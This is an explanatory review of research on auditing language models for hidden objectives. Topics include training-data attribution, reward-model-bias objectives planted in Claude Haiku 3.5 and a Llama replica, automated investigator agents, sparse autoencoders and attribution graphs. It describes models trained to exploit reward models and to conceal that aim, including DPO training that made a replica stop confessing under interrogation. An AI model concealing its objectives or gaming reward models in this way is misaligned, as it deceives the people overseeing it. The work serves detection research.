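In all these tests, the researchers already knew which examples had caused the behaviour. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) looked for unwanted behaviour that they had not planted in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers had trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the accepted response to a prompt over the rejected one. To make the 378,341 pairs of responses, the developers collected responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them.

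Xiao and Aranguri began without a specific fault in mind. For a random sample of real user prompts, they measured how DPO had changed the model's response to each, as a difference in activations. For a random sample of preference pairs, they measured the difference between the accepted and rejected responses. They then compared every change with every pair and grouped those with similar patterns.

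Some of the groups were harmless. The model had learned to put section titles in bold and to reply at greater length to "Hi". Another group contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the model had refused before DPO but now answered. In further tests, it sometimes complied with a harmful request when the user added an innocent condition, such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 such prompts, it gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time, compared with almost never before DPO.

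No other experiment on training data comes closer to discovery, since nobody had noticed this behaviour beforehand. It worked because the behaviour showed up in an ordinary sample of user prompts. Such a sample might not include a trigger as rare as the year 2024 or a particular emoji. A person also had to look at the groups and recognise which one was worrying.

To trace the behaviour, the researchers averaged the activation differences between harmful responses and refusals over 150 new prompts. They tested the resulting direction by adding it to the activations of the model from before DPO. This steering raised compliance from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with a condition attached, but hardly changed the response to plain harmful requests. They then ranked all the preference pairs by their similarity to the direction. The top-ranked pairs contained harmful requests for which the accepted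 response complied and the rejected one refused, apparently because the automatic grading had preferred the wrong response.

Xiao and Aranguri compared this ranking with LESS, a random order and a language model's toxicity ratings. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining.

| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
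| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |
| Activation differences | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |

Removing the top 30,000 pairs ranked by activation differences cut harmful responses by 63%. Switching the labels of those pairs, so that the refusal became the accepted response, cut harmful responses by 78%. A third intervention removed all pairs from the four source models, out of 20, that were most overrepresented among the top-ranked pairs. With a variant of the ranking that takes each pair's best match among the 150 prompts, this cut harmful responses by 85%, to 1.17%. With the main ranking, the rate fell to 2.33%.

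The 78% reduction needs some caution because switching 30,000 random labels also reduced harmful responses, by 35%. Switching labels also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever ranking was used, while removal did not lower the score.

The toxicity ratings did better than the activation differences when only 3,000 pairs were removed, but worse when more were removed. Someone who already knows that the problem is harmful compliance may do nearly as well by asking a language model to read the data. The ratings cost about $500 for the whole dataset, compared with $30 for activation differences and $320 for LESS. LESS did worse with 30,000 pairs removed than with 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that gradients become unreliable for examples that have little in common with the behaviour.

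The study covers one behaviour in one family of models, mainly because of limited access to training materials. To check a ranking by retraining, researchers need the training data and the checkpoint from before the relevant training stage. Xiao and Aranguri write that OLMo is the only recent, competitive open model whose developers have released both. An outside auditor could not have run this experiment on most other models.

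### When the whole dataset pulls the same way

Some behaviours do not come from an identifiable group of bad examples. In emergent misalignment, developers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, and it then behaves badly in unrelated conversations. This resembles a hidden objective because one disposition affects the model's behaviour in many situations, although nobody trains these models to conceal it.

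Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets, which contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics respectively. Half of each dataset was benign. They removed the examples that ranked highest for the "evil" direction, retrained the model and had another language model score how evil its answers were. Concept Influence was the best of the four methods on every dataset. The activation methods, which need little compute, beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with misaligned opinions. On faulty mathematics, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so there is little reason to expect its activations to point in the "evil" direction, even if training on many wrong sums moves the model that way.

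The attribution methods that need the least compute seem to be least reliable when the cause looks unrelated to the bad behaviour. This is a serious drawback for finding hidden flaws, because attribution is most useful for those causes. A person who reads the data can already spot an example that looks like the behaviour.

Using a direction instead of one output also helps when other content in the output dilutes the behaviour being traced, as happened with the wrong letter. One of the fine-tuned models answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and the answer mentioned identity verification and free speech law. Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to sort the most influential training examples by topic. The examples found by ordinary influence functions covered topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food, while those found by Concept Influence covered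 oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The methods that need little compute did well on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of human-written conversations that is 2–3% toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

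In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, with no innocent examples to separate out. Afterwards, 45% of the model's answers to 44 varied questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the advice made almost no difference. Removing the most influential 20% reduced the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Each figure comes from 12 training runs.

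The ranking is therefore informative, but filtering the data with even a good ranking couldn't remove the behaviour, because the remaining advice was enough to teach it. Training on only the least influential examples also produced a misaligned model. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) similarly reports that no small subset of examples is critical to a network learning a concept.

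Paulo and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on average precision or similar scores alone. They trained a model on an even mixture of good and bad advice and ranked the examples in two ways. WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether text is harmful, separated good from bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. Influence functions reached only 0.917, but removing examples by their influence worked at least as well as removing them by WildGuard's ranking. Some bad advice affects the model more than other bad advice, and a score based on planted labels doesn't measure that difference.

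The influential examples also differ between models. Influence rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers or education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's ranking generally worked less well than using OLMo's own, so an auditor can't expect the same result from a substitute model that needs less compute.

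A ranking of training examples by influence also doesn't show why the top examples matter. Influential advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but Paulo and colleagues could not find a property that accounted for the scores. For a hidden objective, someone would still have to read the top examples and work out what they have in common, as human auditors with access to training data have done.

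### Reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to rank. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring rule rewards them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. These responses, called rollouts, are the training data, and they change as the model changes. The hidden objective of pleasing reward models could plausibly arise in this kind of training.

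Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether gradient methods can find the rollouts that caused a behaviour. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A short round of supervised training taught the association, and a bonus reward then reinforced it during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining lowered the rate of "QZXBT" answers by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect. The rewarded rollouts were therefore a cause of the behaviour, so a good attribution method should find them.

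The three gradient estimators reached a precision of about 0.4, more than four times chance. But Nautiyal also ranked the training steps by gradient size, with no reference to "QZXBT", and got a similar precision of 0.39 to 0.42. This ranking beat the best of the three estimators in two of the three training runs.

GRPO, the training algorithm, explains this result. It compares the responses in each group with one another, so a group in which every response gets the same reward has no effect on the model. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, which produced larger gradients. The methods had found the steps where the model was learning something, but not specifically those that taught it "QZXBT". Among the early steps alone, every method performed close to chance.

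Comparing individual rollouts within a group was also inconclusive. By that stage nearly every response contained "QZXBT", so responses without it were improbable under the model, and a simple measure of that probability predicted the label at least as well as the gradient methods did. After Nautiyal corrected for this, the cosine method had AUCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three training runs, where guessing gives 0.5. When he sampled new responses from the second model, the method's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, so a single run could have suggested either that the method worked or that it didn't.

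In all three runs, however, the gradient for the "QZXBT" token itself pointed in a similar direction to a target built from real responses that contained it. Over a whole response, the other tokens outweighed this signal, much as the explanation about mugs outweighed the wrong letter. Scoring short passages instead of whole rollouts may therefore work better. The evidence so far comes from one small model and one planted word, and it is unclear whether the signal would survive for a behaviour such as flattery, which is spread over an entire response.

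## What happened when teams searched for a planted objective?

In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a language model with a planted objective and asked them to work out what it was. Three succeeded. Later work on the same model suggests that much of their success came from access to its training data, which auditors outside a company rarely have.

Four teams are too few to estimate how often such an audit works. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would be compatible with a chance from about 19% to 99% (a 95% confidence interval).

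### Planting the objective

The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Sheshadri and colleagues later rebuilt on Llama. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe two stages in the target's training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

In the first stage, the model was trained on a large body of text that included synthetic documents about a fictional paper, *Persistent Systematic Biases in RLHF Reward Models*, attributed to the University of Oxford. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that uses reward models.) The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. Others could hurt someone, such as rating answers lower when they tell the user to see a doctor.

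In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The developers held out the other five.

The objective of getting high scores from reward models gives the model a reason to conceal that objective. According to the synthetic documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers which admit that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour. The developers also put a special prefix in front of these documents so that the model wouldn't reveal its objective when someone sampled text from it with an empty prompt. Scanners that look for memorised training text depend on this kind of sampling.

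Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an announcement of later research, defines winning as uncovering the single motivation behind all the odd behaviours, so an auditor who reports only that the model puts chocolate in every recipe loses.

### Why held-out biases are evidence of an objective

Training could have affected the model in at least three ways. It might have learned 47 separate habits, picked up the behaviours from the documents alone without practising them, or learned to do whatever reward models rate highly. If chocolate is among the 47 practised biases, all three explanations predict chocolate in the onion soup, so finding it there doesn't show which is right.

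The five held-out biases can show whether the model has learned a general aim or a set of separate habits. If the habits are separate, practising the other 47 biases in the second stage should leave these five unchanged. If reading the documents is enough, the model should exploit the five before that stage begins, and practice should add nothing. Only a more general aim would make the model exploit them more often after practising the others. The test is therefore how much exploitation of the five increases during the second stage, rather than the final rate.

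Sheshadri and colleagues measured this change in their replica. For each of five of the practised biases and all five held-out ones, they generated 100 prompts that gave an obvious opportunity to exploit the bias, and had another language model judge the answers. They also tried the second stage with two different methods, DPO, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate the high-scoring answers.

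DPO increased the model's exploitation of both the practised and the held-out biases. Supervised fine-tuning increased it for the practised biases but reduced it for the held-out ones, to below the level the model had reached from reading the documents. Although both versions used the same documents and the same high-scoring answers, DPO produced something like an objective, while supervised fine-tuning produced something closer to a list of habits.

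Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the cause may be imperfect filtering. They used a classifier to try to remove every training example in which a held-out bias could apply, but it probably missed some. If adding chocolate to recipes were a held-out bias and a few recipes without chocolate remained in the data, supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to copy those recipes, including the lack of chocolate. DPO learns only from the difference between two answers, so it would learn nothing about chocolate if neither recipe contained it.

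Even if held-out behaviour clearly rises, the model might be following the invented study rather than trying to please reward models in general. Sheshadri and colleagues helped distinguish these possibilities by putting a new bias in the prompt and attributing it to either a reward model or another judge. The Llama replica followed the bias only slightly more when it was attributed to a reward model. In the original Haiku model, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training, which is stronger evidence of an objective that extends beyond the 52 listed preferences.

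### Automated investigators

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and expert auditors are scarce. In July 2025, Anthropic reported having AI agents play the same game to try to get around these problems. Researchers can restart an agent from the same state as often as they like, so they can measure its success rate and see how it changes when they add or remove a tool.

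The investigator agent could talk to the target, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools to inspect its internal features. In one example, the agent used these features to form the hypothesis that the target recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it by asking the target ordinary questions.

Working alone, the agent solved the game in 13% of runs under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses, which is easy to do in a long investigation because the agent chooses its own next question. If it suspects a commercial bias, it will probably ask about shopping and banking, and this model will give plenty of suspicious answers. It may never ask for Python code, where the odd behaviour has nothing to do with selling.

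Anthropic addressed this by running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings in an outer loop, which raised the solve rate to 42%. Separate runs are likely to start with different guesses, so one agent's fixation on a wrong guess does less damage. If each run succeeded independently 13% of the time, the chance of at least one success in n runs would be 1 − 0.87ⁿ, which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. Those figures assume that somebody can pick out the correct report. In practice, the outer loop has to weigh a few correct diagnoses against many confidently stated wrong ones, although it can also combine partial findings from different runs.

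Anthropic also published the record of one investigation, which lasted about 780 turns. The agent started with a considerable hint, since its opening notes state that the target has intentional alignment problems and that its developers trained it on high-reward answers and then against a reward model. By turn 30, the agent had settled on a diagnosis of commercial bias caused by reward-model training. It kept this diagnosis until around turn 126, when a search of the training data returned more than 175 matches for the biases and led it to the invented Oxford study. By turn 132, it had changed its diagnosis to training on fictional research.

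The agent then investigated for another 650 turns, and its diagnosis became worse. It found the same odd behaviours in answers about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting. It reasoned that no study of reward models would cover such subjects, and concluded with 95% confidence that the cause was coordinated false content across many areas of knowledge. The agent mistook generalisation for evidence against a single aim. A model that has learned to seek high scores from reward models can be expected to do so on subjects outside the study's examples. If it has learned to include atomic numbers for a higher score, it will also include them in an answer about bees.

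Its final report lists 139 behaviours, but the documents describe only 52 biases, so at least 87 entries must be duplicates, side effects, ordinary habits of language models or mistakes. One of these entries is giving several examples when one would do. The report describes the bottled water and the chocolate and mentions the fictional study, but a developer reading it would still have to work out the objective.

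Anthropic cautions that the solve rates may overstate how well the agent would do on an unfamiliar model, because the researchers used this game both to develop the agent and to test it, though they took precautions against overfitting. Anthropic also notes that agents fail in ways that people don't, such as losing track of their progress over a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human team as much.

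The rates also don't measure false alarms, because there was always something to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in a later test. A human working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This is encouraging, but Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything.

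### How much did the training data give away?

The tools that mattered most to the investigator agent were interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning rather than exact wording. These two routes to the answer, one through the model and one through the data, were less independent than they look.

The interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, which learns its features from text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded when the autoencoder was trained on the same text as the target model, including the synthetic documents, but failed when those documents were absent. They say the autoencoder may have served as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. The human audit that used a sparse autoencoder had the same advantage, because that autoencoder was also trained on the synthetic documents.

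Anthropic reports that the successful tools in its earlier experiments helped the auditor trace the odd behaviour to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise write that success in earlier work "crucially relied on training data access". I see no reason to dispute this.

Text search and semantic search find documents that resemble the query. They don't estimate how much a document influenced the model, so they aren't training-data attribution in the strict sense. They work well here because the invented study describes each behaviour and its supposed cause in plain words. An auditor who has noticed the chocolate can search for "chocolate" and find an explanation. If a model learned to please reward models through ordinary reinforcement learning, its training data might contain no such document, in which case the same search would return only recipes.

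More data can even make the search harder. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with a new agent and varied which data it could search. Agents did better when they could search only the pretraining text, which contained the synthetic documents, than when they could also search the data from later training. They seemed to assume that misalignment comes from later training, so they looked mainly there when they could. With only the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once.

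In the same experiment, the researchers tested a tool that might remove the need for the data. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both initially copied from the target. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. The researchers trained the pair to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. They trained this autoencoder and a new sparse autoencoder on generic text that included none of the synthetic documents.

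Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read the autoencoder's texts for each part of the answer. Some of these texts described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. For example, it had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented reward-model bias.

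This weakens the case that finding the objective requires the training data, but some of the conditions were favourable. The autoencoder began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained the target's knowledge of the invented study. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer of this model represents reward-model bias, and trained the autoencoder on that layer. An autoencoder trained on a later layer produced texts that mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers, which would take considerable computation. The texts also sometimes include false claims.

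The scoring also differs from the 2025 test. A report won if it established that the target model had knowledge of its biases as a documented phenomenon. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the earlier grading instructions because those gave too little weight to evidence from the model's internals. They adjusted the new instructions until the automated grader agreed with two researchers on 22 reports. They also used a different agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, partly because it had no knowledge of the original game. Their win rates therefore can't be compared directly with the 13% and 42%. In their experiment, the natural language autoencoder helped agents connect the quirks to a cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found.

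### Training the replica not to confess

Sheshadri and colleagues released their Llama replica in December 2025 so others could test auditing methods on it. They trained it in the same three stages as the original, but used DPO instead of reinforcement learning, which needs more complex software.

For the second stage, they sampled six answers to each prompt. For four of these, they instructed the model to maximise its reward-model score and had it plan privately how to exploit the biases, then discarded the plan and kept the answer. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the two answers that exploited the most biases over the two that exploited the fewest. The model therefore learned to exploit the biases without being instructed to.

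At this point, the model still confessed when questioned. In one conversation, it cited the invented Oxford study and mentioned that reward models penalise such admissions.

To stop this, the researchers used Claude as an interrogator. Claude generated ways to make the model reveal its objective and turned each into a conversation. Sometimes it could write the first words of the model's replies, and sometimes it was given the biases in advance. For each attempt, the researchers sampled the model's answers with and without an instruction to deny everything, then paired answers that concealed the objective with answers that revealed it. They used DPO on these pairs to train the model to prefer concealment.

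They then ran 100 new three-turn interrogations on the model from every stage. They tested three settings, in which the interrogator could not write the start of the model's replies, could write it, or knew the biases. Before the last stage, the interrogator obtained confessions in all three settings. Afterwards, the confession rate was close to zero in all three. The model still exploited the biases as often as before, so the symptoms were still visible.

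These interrogations came from the same procedure as the training examples, so they are a fairly easy test of concealment. A model could learn to resist one style of interrogation and still reveal its objective under another. Two techniques from the original study are a better test because the replica was not trained to resist them.

### Asking the model to write as someone else

In user persona sampling, the auditor ends the prompt with the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model writes the user's next message. The model may conceal things only when it writes as the assistant. Before the replica learned to conceal its objective, Sheshadri and colleagues asked it about its hidden goal and got a reply full of needless decimals. When they then had it write the user's next message, the imagined user complained about the decimals and mentioned studies showing that AI models tend to add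 them. After the concealment training, the imagined user just asked the assistant about its purpose.

In third-person sampling, the auditor leaves out the chat format and gives the model an unfinished passage about an AI assistant. One example describes an assistant that inappropriately puts chocolate in recipes, and the text breaks off just before giving the root cause. Before the concealment training, the replica continued the passage by describing the penalties that reward models impose for admitting flaws in RLHF. Afterwards, it wrote that the system tries to satisfy users based on patterns in their behaviour. That is a plausible guess about almost any chat model, so an auditor would learn little from it.

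This version of third-person sampling needs a known symptom to start from, so it is closer to explaining a behaviour than to discovering one. User persona sampling can start from a general question about the model's goals, but the auditor has to recognise a useful clue in what may look like an ordinary user's complaint. Sheshadri and colleagues later included both techniques in their benchmark of 56 models, where they called user persona sampling "text completion".

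On the original Haiku model, 1.2% of samples from user persona sampling revealed information about the biases, compared with 11.4% from third-person sampling. For a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer, an auditor would need about 250 samples at the lower rate and 25 at the higher rate. Even the lower rate could be useful, because samples are easy to generate and 250 is a manageable number to read, provided the auditor can recognize a revealing answer.

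Sheshadri and colleagues ran both techniques 100 times each on the finished replica, and they almost never worked. For third-person sampling, this is a real difference from the original, since a technique that succeeds 11.4% of the time would practically never fail 100 times in a row. The evidence of a difference is much weaker for user persona sampling, because at a true success rate of 1.2%, 100 samples would contain no revealing answer about 30% of the time. The replica may therefore be no better than the original at resisting this technique.

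Both techniques had revealed the objective in the replica before the concealment training, so the choice of Llama doesn't by itself explain the difference. The effect of that training seems to have spread from the assistant's replies to other kinds of text. An auditor therefore can't assume that an objective hidden in the assistant's replies will show up when the model writes in another role.

The replica's internals may be more informative. Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature in a public sparse autoencoder that was active across several of the biases, but they did not run an auditing game to test whether auditors could use it to find the objective.

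## What do sparse features and attribution graphs reveal about a hidden objective?

A model that has learned not to talk about its objective may still represent it internally, where an auditor with access to the activations could find it. Activations are hard to interpret because a large language model produces a list of thousands of numbers for each token at each layer, and most of these numbers have no clear meaning individually. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the concepts.

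### Training a sparse autoencoder

The usual design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe, takes an activation x and computes

z = ReLU(E(x − p) + q)

x̂ = Dz + p

The first line is the encoder. It works out how active each feature is, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation by adding up fixed directions (the columns of D), one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activity in z. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets p and q to minimise

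‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σz

The first term is large when the rebuilt activation differs from the original. The second is large when the total activation of the features is high, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the autoencoder has three directions, "recipes" (1, 0), "chocolate" (0, 1) and "reward-model bias" (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly with recipes at 1.2 and chocolate at 1.6, or with reward-model bias alone at 2. The sparsity penalty is 2.8λ with the two features and 2λ with the one, so training favours the single feature. But if the autoencoder had never learned the reward-model bias direction, it could still rebuild the activation exactly from the other two, and an auditor would see only recipes and chocolate. This may be why the sparse autoencoder in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiment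 showed chocolate but not reward-model bias.

Gao and colleagues drop the second term and keep only the k most active features for each activation, setting the rest to zero. This avoids the penalty's tendency to shrink every feature's activity towards zero. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in some of their autoencoders stopped responding to any input, but with countermeasures the share was 7% in the largest one.

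They then replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the rebuilt ones. The model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The features therefore missed much of what GPT-4 uses, so an auditor can't assume they would include a hidden objective.

### Reading the features

The autoencoder identifies each feature only by a number. To find out what a feature represents, an auditor can look at the texts on which it is most active, check which tokens its direction makes more likely, or steer the model with it and read the output. Language models can label every feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

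Feature labels can easily be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well on a common automatic test because it covers every case where the feature is active, even though it also covers many where the feature is inactive. The problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

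There are also far too many active features to read. In their benchmark of 56 models, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI auditor features with ready-made labels from Goodfire's public autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B. They ran each model on 50 prompts and kept the 50 most active features at every token, which would produce 250,000 entries per model if each prompt had 100 tokens. So they had Claude Haiku 4.5 discard features with labels about grammar or other low-level properties, and then discard tokens where the remaining features did not form a coherent group.

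Some filter of this kind is unavoidable, but it depends on the feature labels. An existing label describes what a feature did in the original model, and fine-tuning can give that feature a new use.

### Feature 30277

This seems to have happened in the Llama replica of the model that aims to please reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues examined the replica with the same Goodfire autoencoder, which had not been trained on the replica or its synthetic documents. For each feature, they added up its activation at the assistant token, which marks the start of the model's reply, over all the prompts in their preference data, and then examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

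One of these, feature 30277, activates in conversations at the tokens where the model exploits a bias, such as when it puts a country's population in brackets, uses a needless decimal, recommends a film, urges the user to vote or turns a contrast into a compare-and-contrast list. It also activates in the synthetic training documents, at mentions of the invented Oxford study and descriptions of the biases. The shared feature would give an auditor who had noted the decimals and film recommendations as separate quirks good reason to suspect a common cause.

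However, the feature has several meanings. In the original Llama, it is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemical terms, but also on text about machine learning and AI. Sheshadri and colleagues think its activity on AI text may explain why training connected it to reward-model biases. A label written for the original model would probably mention science or technology, so an auditor who saw that label next to an answer about the population of Peru might well dismiss the feature as irrelevant.

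The search came closer to discovery than most work with internal features, since it ranked features over a broad set of user prompts without reference to any particular bad output. But recognising the right feature was much easier for these researchers than it would be for an auditor, because they had built the model and could compare each feature with a list of its biases. Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether feature 30277 would have helped an auditing team. They report no test of suppressing the feature, so it may accompany the biased behaviour without causing it.

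### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph also shows how features affect one another and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Anthropic used on the original Haiku model with the hidden objective.

A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. The method replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses its features to predict an MLP's output instead of rebuilding its own input. "Cross-layer" means that a feature can contribute to the MLP output at its own layer and at every later one:

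aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₘ = D₁ₘa₁ + D₂ₘa₂ + … + Dₘₘaₘ

Here xₖ is the activation entering layer k, aₖ is the activity of the features at that layer, and ŷₘ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer m. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. As with the autoencoder, training penalises both prediction errors and feature activity.

The substitute often predicts a different token from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues put their largest transcoder into a small 18-layer model, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. The set left out tokens that were very easy to predict.

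To make a graph for one prompt, the researchers:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. They hold these patterns fixed from then on.
2. Add an error node at each token and layer, which supplies whatever the transcoder failed to predict.
3. Calculate the edge from each active feature s to each later node t as A = aₛ·w, where aₛ is the activity of s, and w is the strength of its direct connections to t.
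4. Remove nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes, at the cost of 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Label the remaining features and group those that play similar roles.
6. Change groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature that promotes an inappropriate ingredient has a threshold of 4, and it receives 3 from a feature for reward-model bias and 2 from a feature for recipes. The total of 5 makes it active, but neither input would be enough alone. An objective that is present in every conversation can therefore affect the answer only when the user asks for a recipe. The graph would show both inputs, whereas scores on the words of the prompt would show only the request for a recipe and perhaps the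 chat format.

The error nodes make the graph reproduce the model's output exactly on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that these nodes absorb everything the transcoder fails to capture. This means the exact match is not evidence that the features account for the answer, so the last step, changing features in the original model, is important.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of that step in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

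### The hidden goal in Claude Haiku 3.5

Lindsey and colleagues then applied the method to the Haiku variant that Marks and colleagues had trained to please reward models. They trained a transcoder with 10 million features on text that included the synthetic documents about the Oxford study but no conversations.

One feature represented the biases described in that study. In ordinary training text, it was active almost only where the study or its biases came up. The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements in the Human/Assistant chat format, and the feature was active in all 100, whatever the subject. Without the chat format, it was active in only one of the same texts, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. (One of the biases concerns poems.) Five other features that seemed related to the biases were active in 19% to 100% of the chats and at most 3% of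 the plain texts.

In the attribution graphs, the bias features receive input mainly from features for the chat format and for AI. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training tied the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant character, perhaps because this was the simplest way for the model to learn its goal.

They tested the role of these features in three cases where the model exploited a bias. In the first, which involved a held-out bias, a user asks for a one-line poem. The model writes it and then adds a short rhyme about having written a poem, as it does in about 85% of sampled answers. In the graph for the word "And", which opens the extra rhyme, the bias features and a group of poetry features jointly activate features for adding something to a finished text.

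In the second case, the user asks about top law schools. The model lists five, then either reminds the user to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime or encourages them to vote. Here the bias features combine with features related to law. The table gives the results of inhibiting the bias features.

| Added text | Practised in training? | Normally | Bias features inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme about the poem | No | About 48% | About 12% |
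| Advice to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Encouragement to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

The first row gives the probability of a continuation with the extra rhyme. The other two rows come from 50 continuations sampled after the list of law schools. Normally, 49 of the 50 had one of the two additions, but only three did when the bias features were inhibited. This is strong evidence that the features help cause the behaviour on these prompts.

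The third case involved mentioning chocolate, which the model had practised in training. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, in one word, it answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Most of the support came from other pathways, including features for herbs and aromatics, which have nothing to do with chocolate in ordinary recipes. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had taught the model a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food comes up, alongside the more general goal.

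Steering against the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". This can happen even if the bias features contribute little, because the researchers inhibit a feature by pushing it below zero, which does more than remove its contribution. Suppose "chocolate" gets 5 points from the habit and 1 from the bias features, while "vegetables" has 4.5. Removing the bias features would leave "chocolate" ahead with 5 points, but reversing their contribution from 1 to −1 would leave it behind with 4. For the same reason, removing the features might have had a smaller effect than the table shows.

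The model may therefore do some things because of a general aim and others largely out of habit. Sheshadri and colleagues had used held-out biases to distinguish an objective from a set of habits, and the graphs suggest that one model can have both. There is only one graph for each behaviour, so it's hard to know how general this division is. An auditor who started from chocolate, the most conspicuous symptom, would have got the least help from the graph.

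### Would the graphs have uncovered the goal?

In this case, the researchers explained behaviour they already knew about. They knew the goal and had examples of the biases. Their transcoder had also learned its features from documents describing those biases, as had the sparse autoencoder in the human audit.

The observation about chat format, however, suggests a way to discover a hidden goal. An auditor could list the features that are active in every conversation but rarely in other text, even without noticing anything odd in the answers. In this model, the list would include a feature whose clearest examples concern a study of biases in reward models. Lindsey and colleagues propose inspecting such features to audit a model's most ingrained traits. A good test would use auditors who don't know the goal and a transcoder that was not trained on the documents. Lindsey and colleagues leave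 open whether their methods could identify subtler goals that no training document describes.

They also warn that failing to find a problem would probably justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. Their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

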